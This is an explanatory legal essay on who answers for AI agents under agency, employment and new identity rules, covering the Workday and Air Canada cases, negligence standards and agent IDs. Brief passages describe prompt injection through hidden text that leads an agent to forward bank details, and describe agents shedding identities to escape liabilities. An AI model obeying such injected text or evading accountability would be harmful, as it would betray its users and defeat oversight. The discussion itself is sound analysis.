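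A general duty of loyalty suits this problem because nobody could list every way to steer a shopper. It would not ban commissions outright, because a human agent may generally take one if the principal knows about it and agrees. Much would therefore depend on what counts as agreement. If a sentence deep in the terms of service were enough, developers could carry on much as before. The user would benefit far more from a notice beside the $450 item saying that the developer earns money from the sale and that a cheaper item is available.

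### Why software cannot take the job

Under the Restatement, only persons can be principals or agents, and "persons" means people, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. Its commentary explicitly treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty tool. The commentary was written in 2006, when programs were much simpler, but the objection concerns legal capacity, so it also applies to very capable programs.

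Software cannot consent, and consent matters because a human agent who gives it accepts the duty of loyalty and the risk of having to pay if he breaks it. Desai and Riedl consider the idea that developers already punish AI models, because training can give a model a negative score for poor performance. Such a score would not reimburse anyone for a $1,900 ticket, and Desai and Riedl think it is probably a mistake to compare these scores to human penalties.

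*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can use agency rules to attribute an AI system's conduct to people without making the system a legal person. The airline ticket example partly supports this. Apparent authority and ratification depend on what the user and the airline said and did, so courts could apply similar rules whether or not the AI agent is a person. But the duties of loyalty, care and reimbursement require someone to owe them.

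Desai and Riedl worry that companies could avoid responsibility by treating software as a person, and Air Canada has tried something close to this. In 2022, its chatbot told a customer that he could get a discount, which the airline later refused to give him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the defence. Agency law would not have helped Air Canada much either, because a company that has a representative answer customers' questions usually has to stand by the answers.

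### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

American legislators had dealt with part of this problem by 2000. The federal E-SIGN Act of that year and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, both use the term "electronic agent". It means a program or other automated system, such as an ordinary online checkout, that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing what it does at the time. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version of the Uniform Act, under which two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

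Despite the name, these statutes do not make the software a legal agent. The federal act protects an automated contract only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The official commentary on the state act treats the program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The program does not have to consent, and nobody has to ask how far its authority extends.

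For the woman with the $1,900 ticket, this approach is simpler than agency law and probably harsher. Her $500 limit was a private instruction to her own tool, so she would most likely owe the airline the full price. The state act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, such as typing 11 tickets instead of 1. The system must have given them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and they must act promptly and not have benefited from the deal. This rule fits her case badly because her own software made the mistake. The airline probably also showed a confirmation page, where a customer could normally catch an error, but the AI agent clicked through it.

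In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it without a human reviewing each step. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding which of them is treated as having taken the system's actions. If they haven't agreed on one, the actions count as those of the person who used the system for that purpose.

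Under the model law, the other party also cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. An ordinary $1,900 fare would not alert the airline to a problem, but forty tickets in the same name on the same flight would, as would an order that arrived with a $500 limit attached. The result is close to that of apparent authority, since both depend heavily on what the airline could reasonably believe, but a court applying the model law would never have to decide whether the software was an agent.

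### Risky agents or safer software

Ayres and Balkin, two Yale law professors, extend the comparison with agents beyond contracts. They note that many legal rules depend on somebody's state of mind. A politician who sues for defamation in the United States, for example, must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A language model that invents a criminal record for the politician has no state of mind to prove, so the people behind it might escape liability.

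Ayres and Balkin propose treating AI programs as "risky agents" without intentions. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. The law considers a human speaker's state of mind partly to protect free speech, because someone who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet about something true. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so the law has little reason to give it the same protection.

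They use agency law to assign responsibility to people, not to the program itself. In their view, people should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with an AI agent, or escape a contract by saying they didn't know what it was doing. Under this approach the woman would owe the airline $1,900, but the developer might be liable to her if it had carelessly released a booking tool that never compared the price with her limit. That division seems fair, because the developer could have added the check and the airline could not have known it was missing.

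However, Ayres and Balkin do not use the agent comparison consistently. When they discuss defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison to a careless journalist. If product law decides those cases, calling the model an agent adds little beyond a reminder that somebody chose to use it.

Desai and Riedl think the comparison encourages people to credit software with human abilities. They prefer to use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Part of their solution is the application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A store that sells through an API decides which requests an AI agent can make, so the agent can't complete a purchase without the store's cooperation. They also want developers to train models to be loyal to their users, and to build systems that explain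 their plans before acting, so users can stop mistakes.

For the $1,900 ticket, technical limits work better than a lawsuit. A payment card with a $500 cap would have blocked the purchase, and a request for approval would have let her refuse the fare. But these limits help only where somebody has installed them, and an agent can sometimes shop without the store's cooperation, as Perplexity's Comet did on Amazon against Amazon's wishes. Loyalty is harder to leave to engineers, because a developer that earns commissions would have to train its model to ignore them. A 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would make some of these design choices legal requirements. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumer AI agents to have documented, limited and revocable permission from their users and to keep records of what they do.

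### Mobley v. Workday

In a prominent American lawsuit about AI and agency, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023 rather than the employers that use its products. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's applicant-screening platform. According to his complaint, he was turned down every time, often within minutes. Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and he argued that Workday was such an agent.

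In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that theory go forward. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates. Chang reports that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intends it. She reasoned that Workday's software, as alleged, did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

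The possible legal agent in this ruling was Workday, a company that can sign contracts, defend a lawsuit and pay damages, although people sometimes describe the ruling as a decision that an AI system can be a legal agent. The ruling also came at an early stage, when a judge asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would be enough if true. No court has found that Workday was in fact the employers' agent or that its software discriminated.

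The court is still deciding who can sue together and for what. In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective for the age claims, which lets people with similar claims join the suit. On June 22, 2026, she mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that these include a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In July the judge refused to let Workday take an early appeal on the age claims to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

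On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and opposed the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing on breaking up the collective is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

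If the court reaches the question of whether Workday was an agent, control will probably be the hardest element to establish. Employers cannot see the rules by which the software ranks people, let alone supervise each ranking, so Workday looks more like an independent supplier. Chang replies that employers still have the right to control Workday, because they can switch features off, check the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. The power to overrule rejections is a convincing example, but any customer can stop buying from a supplier, so the right to end the contract can't by itself make Workday an agent. Chang therefore distinguishes vendors that influence the decision, for example by scoring applicants, from those that only provide a database.

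The same reasoning might help the woman with the $1,900 ticket. The company that runs her AI agent, unlike the software, can agree to act for her, owe her loyalty and pay her back. She also has some control over the company, because she sets the task and the price limit and can withdraw her permission. If a court treated the company as her legal agent, she could claim the $1,400 from it, and it would need her informed consent before taking a commission from an airline.

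*Mobley* concerns discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and the court did not address who must pay for a mistaken purchase. The company would also probably point to terms of service in which it promises only to supply software. Under the Restatement, the parties' label does not determine whether an agency relationship exists, so despite those terms a court could consider how the service works and what the company told its customers. An advertisement promising an assistant that shops on the customer's behalf would be useful evidence for her.

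## Treating the AI agent as an employee

Rules about a representative's authority decide who must honour a deal. They do little for someone who never made a deal, such as a cyclist knocked off her bike by a courier. She would normally claim against the courier's employer, and some legal scholars want companies to be responsible for their AI agents in the same way. In March 2026 Britain's competition regulator told businesses that they already have this responsibility towards their customers.

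### When an employer pays

Suppose a property company employs a clerk to read tenants' messages and send out repair crews. One evening a tenant writes that the hallway smells of gas. The clerk files the message under routine repairs, and the next morning an explosion injures a visitor. The visitor can hold the company vicariously liable for the clerk's mistake under the rule of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer".

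The rule applies only if the clerk is an employee, which depends largely on whether the company has the right to control how she does her work. It usually doesn't make a company liable for what an independent plumber does. The clerk must also have committed a wrong herself, which here is negligence, because a reasonably careful clerk would have treated a smell of gas as an emergency.

She must also have been acting within the scope of her employment. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) quotes the test from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Filing tenants' messages is plainly within that scope, but using a tenant's bank details to pay for her own holiday probably isn't. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis,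 2021) adds that employees can act within the scope of employment even when they disobey orders, so the company could not escape liability by producing a memo about gas.

Lior gives the usual reasons for making an innocent employer pay. The clerk may have no money, while the company can pay or insure itself. A company that may have to pay also has a reason to choose, train and supervise its staff carefully.

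The company also has its own duties. If it put an untrained temp in charge of emergency messages, the visitor could sue it for careless training or supervision without showing that the temp was at fault. Careful hiring and training would defeat that claim, but the company could still be vicariously liable for the temp's fault.

### Replacing the clerk

Now suppose an AI agent has taken over the clerk's job and misfiles the same message. The company saves her salary, and unless the visitor can find a person who was careless, it may save the cost of the accident too. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, calls this a loophole in *Employed Algorithms* (2022) and claims that some corporations have already discovered it and are automating quickly to limit their liability. The saving in wages would explain most of that automation just as well, but his argument doesn't depend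 on the motive. The visitor's injuries are the same, and the company, which chose to automate and gains from it, has shed a liability it had when it employed a person.

His remedy is to treat some software as employees. A corporation "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The corporation should then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it. Requiring both control and benefit keeps the test from reaching too far. An office that uses a search engine benefits from the software but cannot fix it, while a social network controls its platform but may gain nothing when someone uses it to commit a crime.

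Existing law covers people who design software to do wrong. Diamantis describes online poster sellers who agreed to fix prices on Amazon's marketplace. One programmed its software to set prices just below the cheapest outside competitor's, and the other programmed its software to match the first seller's prices. The software then did nearly all the work, but prosecutors had no trouble bringing charges because humans had planned the scheme.

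The gap appears when nobody planned the harm. The programmers may work for a different company, or the fault may come from an unexpected combination of one company's software, another's use of it and a third's hardware. Even inside one company, a large team may have written the program without any member making a mistake that a court could attribute to the employer.

Diamantis applies his test to the Uber self-driving car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the street in Arizona in 2018. Uber designed, monitored and modified the software, could override it or shut it down, and stood to profit from it. Under his test, the software's driving was Uber's act. The answer is less clear for the robot that killed Wanda Holbrook in a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015. Her employer benefited from the robot but doesn't seem to have designed it, and may have had no power to modify or stop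 it. If it had no such power, the test would attribute the robot's act to whichever company did.

He admits that these inquiries would be expensive, that several companies may share control, and that nobody can say in advance how much control is "substantial". The existing test for who counts as an employee is also vague, so vagueness alone is a weak reason to reject his proposal. A more serious problem is that controlling the software and profiting from it don't show that a legal wrong occurred.

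### The missing wrong

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led body that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it concluded that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. American courts often describe the employer's liability in similar terms. Lior quotes a ruling from Washington, D.C., that "the master's liability is limited to that of the servant".

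The taskforce left two ways for a company to be liable. It can still be vicariously liable for a person who carelessly misuses AI, such as a supervisor who noticed the software misfiling gas reports and did nothing. Some duties are also "non-delegable", so whoever owes them remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If the explosion had injured the company's own caretaker, the company would probably be liable even if its decision to use the AI agent had been sensible.

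The visitor has no such duty to rely on, so she would have to show that the company itself was negligent in choosing, testing or supervising the software. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) notes that negligence depends on foreseeable harm, and that AI companies often claim they cannot know how their systems reached a harmful decision. That defence seems weak here, because the company could easily have predicted that the AI agent would misfile some messages, even though it could not have predicted which ones. But a company that had tested the software thoroughly and had someone check a sample of its work every day would probably owe the visitor nothing, although it would have had to pay for the same mistake by an equally well-supervised clerk.

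O'Keefe and several coauthors (2025) would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. This would let a court find that an agent had committed a wrong by breaching a duty of care, but the court would still have to decide what care means for a program. Diamantis (2021) doesn't answer that question either, because his test only attributes the software's acts to the company and leaves fault for a separate inquiry.

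### What would count as careless software

One answer is to ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same job. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues that this test is a useful guide for AI in areas where human behaviour has set the norm. The test works well for the gas report, which any competent clerk would have treated as urgent. The AI agent's decision therefore counts as careless, and the visitor recovers what she would have before the company automated.

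In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) objects that the human standard is too low, because software can and should do better than people at many tasks. If four tenants in the same building complained of headaches that evening, a program could connect the messages instantly, while a tired clerk might be excused for missing the pattern. The human standard also gives little guidance on work that no person does, such as answering ten thousand messages at once.

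Judging the AI agent against similar AI systems would avoid both problems, but Diamantis points out that there are often too few of them to set a baseline. Even where there are plenty, many may run on the same model. If that model tends to overlook Portuguese messages about gas, the systems that run on it will share the fault, and the comparison will make it look normal.

Diamantis therefore proposes that an algorithm count as negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all the people and software doing the same kind of work. Suppose property companies receive a million urgent messages a year, and every misfiled message counts as an injury. People handle 800,000 of the messages and misfile ten in a thousand. Software handles the other 200,000 and misfiles five in a thousand. Together they make 9,000 errors, or nine in a thousand, so a new program that misfiles eight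 in a thousand would not count as negligent.

Some years later, software handles 800,000 of the messages and people only 200,000. With the same error rates, the combined rate falls to six in a thousand, and the program that misfiles eight in a thousand is now negligent. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, since the standard gets stricter as software improves. He also says it would encourage firms to release all and only the algorithms that make us safer overall. The example casts some doubt on this, because a company whose clerks still misfile ten in a thousand would make its tenants safer by switching to the program that misfiles eight, but would then be liable for negligence.

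The visitor might have a stronger complaint. Suppose the AI agent that misfiled her host's message has an excellent record. Under a measure based only on overall rates, it was not negligent, so she apparently gets nothing, however obvious the mistake. Courts treat people differently. A driver who runs a red light after thirty spotless years is still negligent, and the employer pays. Diamantis's measure may help companies choose software, but it would leave open part of the loophole he set out to close.

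The simplest answer is to impose liability regardless of fault. Anat Lior, a legal scholar who works on AI liability, argues that the people and companies in control of an AI system should be strictly liable for the harm it does. She accepts that the software can never be liable, so the company's liability is "primary" rather than vicarious. The injured person won't notice the difference, but it can affect whether the company's insurance covers the claim and whether the company can recover the money from someone else.

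Strict liability would help the visitor, and the court wouldn't have to decide what the software should have done. But it covers more cases than the employer's liability it borrows from. If a careful courier hits a child who darts out from between parked cars, the courier has done nothing wrong and the employer owes nothing. Under Lior's rule, a company whose delivery robot did the same would presumably have to pay. There may be good reasons for that, such as encouraging the company to consider how many robots it sends out as well as how carefully they drive. Diamantis replies that strict liability would discourage innovation and handicap domestic firms. Either way, the argument that a company should keep the liability it had for its staff can't justify giving it more.

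That argument best supports the human standard, at least where an AI agent takes over a job that people used to do. The standard preserves the old liability fairly exactly, and courts know how to apply it. It sets a low bar, which is a defect, but the visitor could still claim that the company was itself careless in ignoring better software.

### Can an AI agent leave the scope of its job?

Lior also thinks the limit on scope does not apply to AI agents. Because an AI agent has no life outside its work, she thinks it cannot pursue an independent course of conduct, so its principal is liable for everything it does. This is convincing for ordinary mistakes, but less so when an outsider takes control of the agent. The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, warns that hidden instructions on a web page can trick AI agents into making purchases their users never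 wanted.

Suppose a stranger sends the property company a message with hidden text, and the AI agent obeys it by forwarding the tenants' bank details. A clerk who did this for a bribe might be acting outside the scope of her employment, because she meant to serve only herself and the briber. The software has no intention for a court to examine. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) would instead make companies liable for wrongful harm that machines cause "in the course of deployment". That wording focuses on the job the company gave the machine. Here, the company let a program with access to bank details read messages from strangers, so it seems fair for the company to pay.

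### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal avoided most of these questions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), probably the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought a ticket each way and applied within a week. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to refund the difference.

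Air Canada told the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, but gave no reason. The argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

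Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling therefore rests on the airline's own negligence, so Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot was careless or what a careful one would have said. He said little about what the airline should have done differently. Air Canada had provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and he seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer. If courts reason this way, companies may face something close to strict liability even though no one has adopted it as a rule. The decision is weak authority for that, however, because it did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out.

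### Britain's advice to businesses

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". This holds even if another company designed or supplies the software.

The advice that follows is much like advice about a new recruit. A business should train and test the AI agent before using it, have a person check its decisions regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. For example, if an AI agent that handles refunds repeatedly fails to apply the company's extended returns policy, someone with suitable experience should notice and change its instructions. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate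 customers. The guidance is not legally binding, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* treats it as a useful sign of what the regulator will expect when enforcing the law.

The CMA compares AI agents to employees, while the Jurisdiction Taskforce says that nobody can be vicariously liable for them. These positions are compatible because consumer law places duties on the business itself, whereas vicarious liability depends on first finding a wrong by the software. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund has broken the law whether a clerk, an AI agent or a faulty web form refused it. This protects customers well, but it doesn't help the visitor in the gas explosion, who bought nothing from the property company.

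### Accounts, managers and permissions

Many companies now have AI agents doing office work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG that put the share of organizations deploying them at 11 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 42 percent in the third. Their jobs include customer service, sales and running software systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). A company may set up an agent much like a new hire, with its own account, a list of systems it may use and a human manager.

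Giving an AI agent its own account is a sensible way to run software, because the company can see which actions were the agent's and cut off its access without locking out anyone else. The account doesn't make the agent an employee in law.

The records can still be good evidence of control. If the property company could limit what the AI agent did, read a log of its decisions and switch it off, it had several of the powers Diamantis looks for. The permissions may also help prove that the company itself was negligent. Somebody decided to let the software close gas reports without a human reading them, and a court can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

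A manager's name on a form proves little, because what matters is how much of the AI agent's work that person could actually see and stop. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. For example, a manager who finds each morning that an AI agent has closed four thousand messages can check only a few dozen, and may not understand why the agent closed them.

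The company may also share control with its supplier, which can change the underlying model overnight. Lior would hold everyone with enough control liable together, and gives the example of a tech company whose hiring algorithm discriminates. If the company chose the algorithm's criteria and followed its recommendations, she would hold the company alone responsible. If the criteria came built in, the case for making the supplier share the liability is stronger. An account and a list of permissions would show that the company let the algorithm into its systems, but not who chose the criteria.

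### Companies and private users

The employee comparison fits private users less well than businesses. If the AI agent that overloads a small theatre's booking system belongs to a ticket broker, the broker looks much like an employer. The broker can test the agent, limit how often it retries and watch it work, and makes money from the results. A fan who typed one sentence into an app can do little except switch the agent off. She also hasn't used it to avoid liability for an employee, because she used to buy her tickets herself.

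Diamantis (2020), summarizing his theory on an Oxford law blog, says that holding a corporation liable for an algorithm would be unfair if it never claimed the algorithm's benefit, and unproductive if it lacked enough control to fix it. The fan benefits a little, but making her pay for a night's lost sales would do almost nothing to improve the software. The developer can improve it, and may collect a monthly subscription from her. Under Diamantis's test, the developer is therefore the more plausible employer.

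That leaves the fan in roughly the position of someone who orders a parcel. The customer isn't liable if the courier hits a cyclist on the way to her door, though she might be if she had told him to ignore red lights. Similarly, the fan could be negligent if she told the AI agent to keep sending rapid requests to the theatre's website until it got through.

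## Creating new categories for AI agents

Comparing an AI agent to an employee makes more sense when a ticket broker uses the agent than when a fan uses one through an app, and the other human roles also fit some cases badly. Some researchers would instead write rules specifically for AI agents, much as Britain created new legal roles for driverless cars. They have proposed giving each agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible party, sorting agents into tiers, and imposing legal duties on the software itself.

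### Why human roles may not fit

Rules about people assume that we can tell who did something. If a clerk misfiles a report of a gas leak, her employer can identify her, and firing her stops her from doing it again. A property company that uses an AI agent for the job can start a thousand copies in the morning and shut them down at night. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the problem that AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish, so it may be hard to tell which one caused a harm. Even if the company finds the copy that misfiled the report, shutting it down achieves little, because the other 999 would probably have made the same mistake.

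Copying can also help people escape responsibility. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "identity shedding", in which an AI agent keeps its abilities and money but drops the identity under which it earned a bad reputation or incurred liabilities. The paper compares this to using shell companies.

AI agents also work at any hour and far faster than people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when humans take them but damaging when an AI system takes them at superhuman speed or scale. A fan can reload a theatre's booking page every few seconds without causing trouble, but software that reloads it a thousand times a second can take the site down. A rule written for people may set no limit on reloading, because people can't reload a page fast enough by hand to do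 harm.

An AI agent may also answer to several parties at once. The user sets the task, the deployer may have added standing instructions the user can't see, and the developer can change the underlying model overnight. A human agent who acts for two principals generally needs the informed consent of both. Software can display a conflict-of-interest notice, but nobody can sue it for failing to do so.

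Not all of these differences count against borrowing. Companies also merge, split and dissolve, and the law deals with this partly through registers, where anyone can look up a company and find out where to send a claim. AI agents have no such register, but the proposal for AI agent IDs would create something similar.

### What an AI agent ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The attributes are other information that people dealing with the AI agent might need. The paper suggests that a basic ID include a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any AI agents that created this one or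 that it created.

Two sessions with the same product would have different IDs. This matters because a user may have told the software to commit fraud in one session, or an attacker may have hijacked that session, while the other works normally.

The basic version does not include the user's name, which Chan and colleagues think may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. A separate process, which they call identity binding, links the AI agent to a person or company. In their later paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues compare this to the licence plate and registry that connect a car to a driver. A passer-by who reads a car's plate doesn't learn the owner's name, but the police can look it up. (Florida's delivery robots are less discreet, since they must display the operator's name.)

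To show how IDs could be used to trace an act to its source, Chan and colleagues imagine a user who sets up an AI agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several others, some on different companies' systems, and each places calls through a telephone service. The service stores each agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police use those records to find the agents' deployers, perhaps with a warrant for the deployers' logs. Each ID also links to the first agent, whose deployer can identify the account behind it.

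Chan and colleagues make only modest claims for the ID. It may only save time, since investigators could probably find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses. A scammer could also avoid having an ID by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue them or by running the software at home, unless the telephone service refuses calls without an ID.

IDs look more useful when no single business can see the whole problem. Suppose an AI agent malfunctions and sends junk requests to forty websites. Each site's operator sees only a minor nuisance and may block the agent, but that doesn't protect the other thirty-nine sites. If all forty operators complained about the same ID, the deployer would have good reason to investigate and switch the agent off.

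### How websites sort their visitors

Websites currently rely on cruder methods, such as checking the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to reveal its shopping assistant in this string, and any program can copy the string that an ordinary Chrome browser sends.

Many sites also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Site owners can address separate requests to particular crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, but each crawler has to look for its own name in the file, and compliance is voluntary. Owners also have no standard way to use the file to tell an AI agent that it may buy two tickets for its user but not copy the whole events calendar. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that most scrapers still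 respect robots.txt requests, although some AI companies' bots have ignored them.

Websites have backed up these requests by looking for signs of a machine, such as an internet address with a bad reputation or clicks too fast for a person. Pattison and colleagues explain that this is getting harder because an AI agent can work through a browser where the user is already logged in, and can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave older bots away.

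An AI agent that discloses that it is an AI may do worse under this arrangement than one that hides it. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and writing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Wikipedia had good reason to protect its volunteers from large numbers of machine-written pages, but other developers could conclude that it is safer to conceal that their agents are AI. Developers have more reason to identify their agents if doing so gives the agents access they would otherwise lack.

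### Following one signed request

Web Bot Auth lets automated visitors identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake than a line of text. Suppose a fan asks an AI agent that runs on its developer's servers to buy two tickets from a small theatre's website.

The developer has already created a matching pair of digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. Only the private key can produce the developer's signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key.

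When the AI agent requests the theatre's seating page, the developer's software writes a short text that includes the theatre's web address, the current time, an expiry time and a reference to the key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for this text. The request then goes to the theatre with the signature, these details and the address where the developer publishes its public key.

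The theatre's server, or a security company that screens its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature against the details in the request. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details. It also fails if someone copies the signature and uses it on another website, because the signed text names the theatre. A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key recently signed a request to this theatre. A scraper that has only copied the developer's user-agent string can't produce one.

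The signature does not prove that the fan exists or how many tickets she asked for, and it need not cover the contents of an order. It also usually identifies the developer's service rather than her session, so the theatre may be unable to tell her apart from other users of the same product. Chan and colleagues' ID would let the theatre do so.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about technical protocols in general. They can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. If the AI agent crashes the theatre's booking system, the theatre can use the signature to find out whom to contact first, but it would still have to show that the developer or someone else was at fault.

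Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, proposed Web Bot Auth in 2025, and an internet standards body took it up. OpenAI uses it to sign its ChatGPT agent's requests. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's cloud business can check the signatures for their customers, so a small theatre may not need its own software to do this. Visa has built a scheme for shopping software on the same method. But signing is still voluntary, and in September 2026 Amazon complained that Meta's Muse did not identify itself.

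### Anonymity and gatekeeping

People can read much of the web without giving their names, and an ID requirement could end that for anyone who reads it through an AI agent. Pattison and colleagues would let an AI agent show that a user has authorized it without naming her, at least on sites she could visit anonymously herself. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold her name and disclose it for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

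Both ideas would help, but an ID can identify an AI agent's deployer even if it doesn't include her name. Websites could record the ID and use it to track her, as they do with cookies, and an agent that runs for months could reveal a lot about what she buys and reads. A government could force a deployer to identify herself. Chan and colleagues also worry that an attacker could use someone else's ID to commit a crime, so they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

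IDs would also give power to whoever decides which ones to accept. A hobbyist who runs an AI agent on her own computer has no deployer to issue an ID, so websites might lock her out or leave her little choice but to use a large company's product. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get the certificates needed for encrypted connections.

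A certificate of good behaviour is harder to get right. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman (2009), whom Chan and colleagues cite, found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would limit the power of platforms to keep AI agents out. It would create a new legal category, the "custodial user agent", for software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform on her behalf. The software's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to give such software access on fair terms, though they could charge reasonable fees for heavy use.

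A platform could still refuse an AI agent that failed its security standards, but it would have to explain the refusal to the provider and report it to the FTC. The provider could appeal. Warner introduced the bill in July as the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026).

The draft would shift some of the power to decide which AI agents get access from platforms to the government. It counts a user who runs an AI agent only for herself as a provider, so the hobbyist would have to register with a federal agency before her software could use the official route into her shopping account. The FTC could let her register by certifying her own compliance, which would limit the paperwork. The draft doesn't cover small businesses, so the theatre could still turn away any AI agent.

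### Tiers of AI agents

Demanding an ID from an AI agent looking up a bus timetable would be excessive. Chan and colleagues recommend IDs mainly where AI systems can have a large effect on the world, such as by making large payments or contacting people. They would still let AI agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. This amounts to tiers based on what the software can affect. A shop might let any AI agent read its prices, ask for an ID at the checkout, and require a verified buyer for a $10,000 order.

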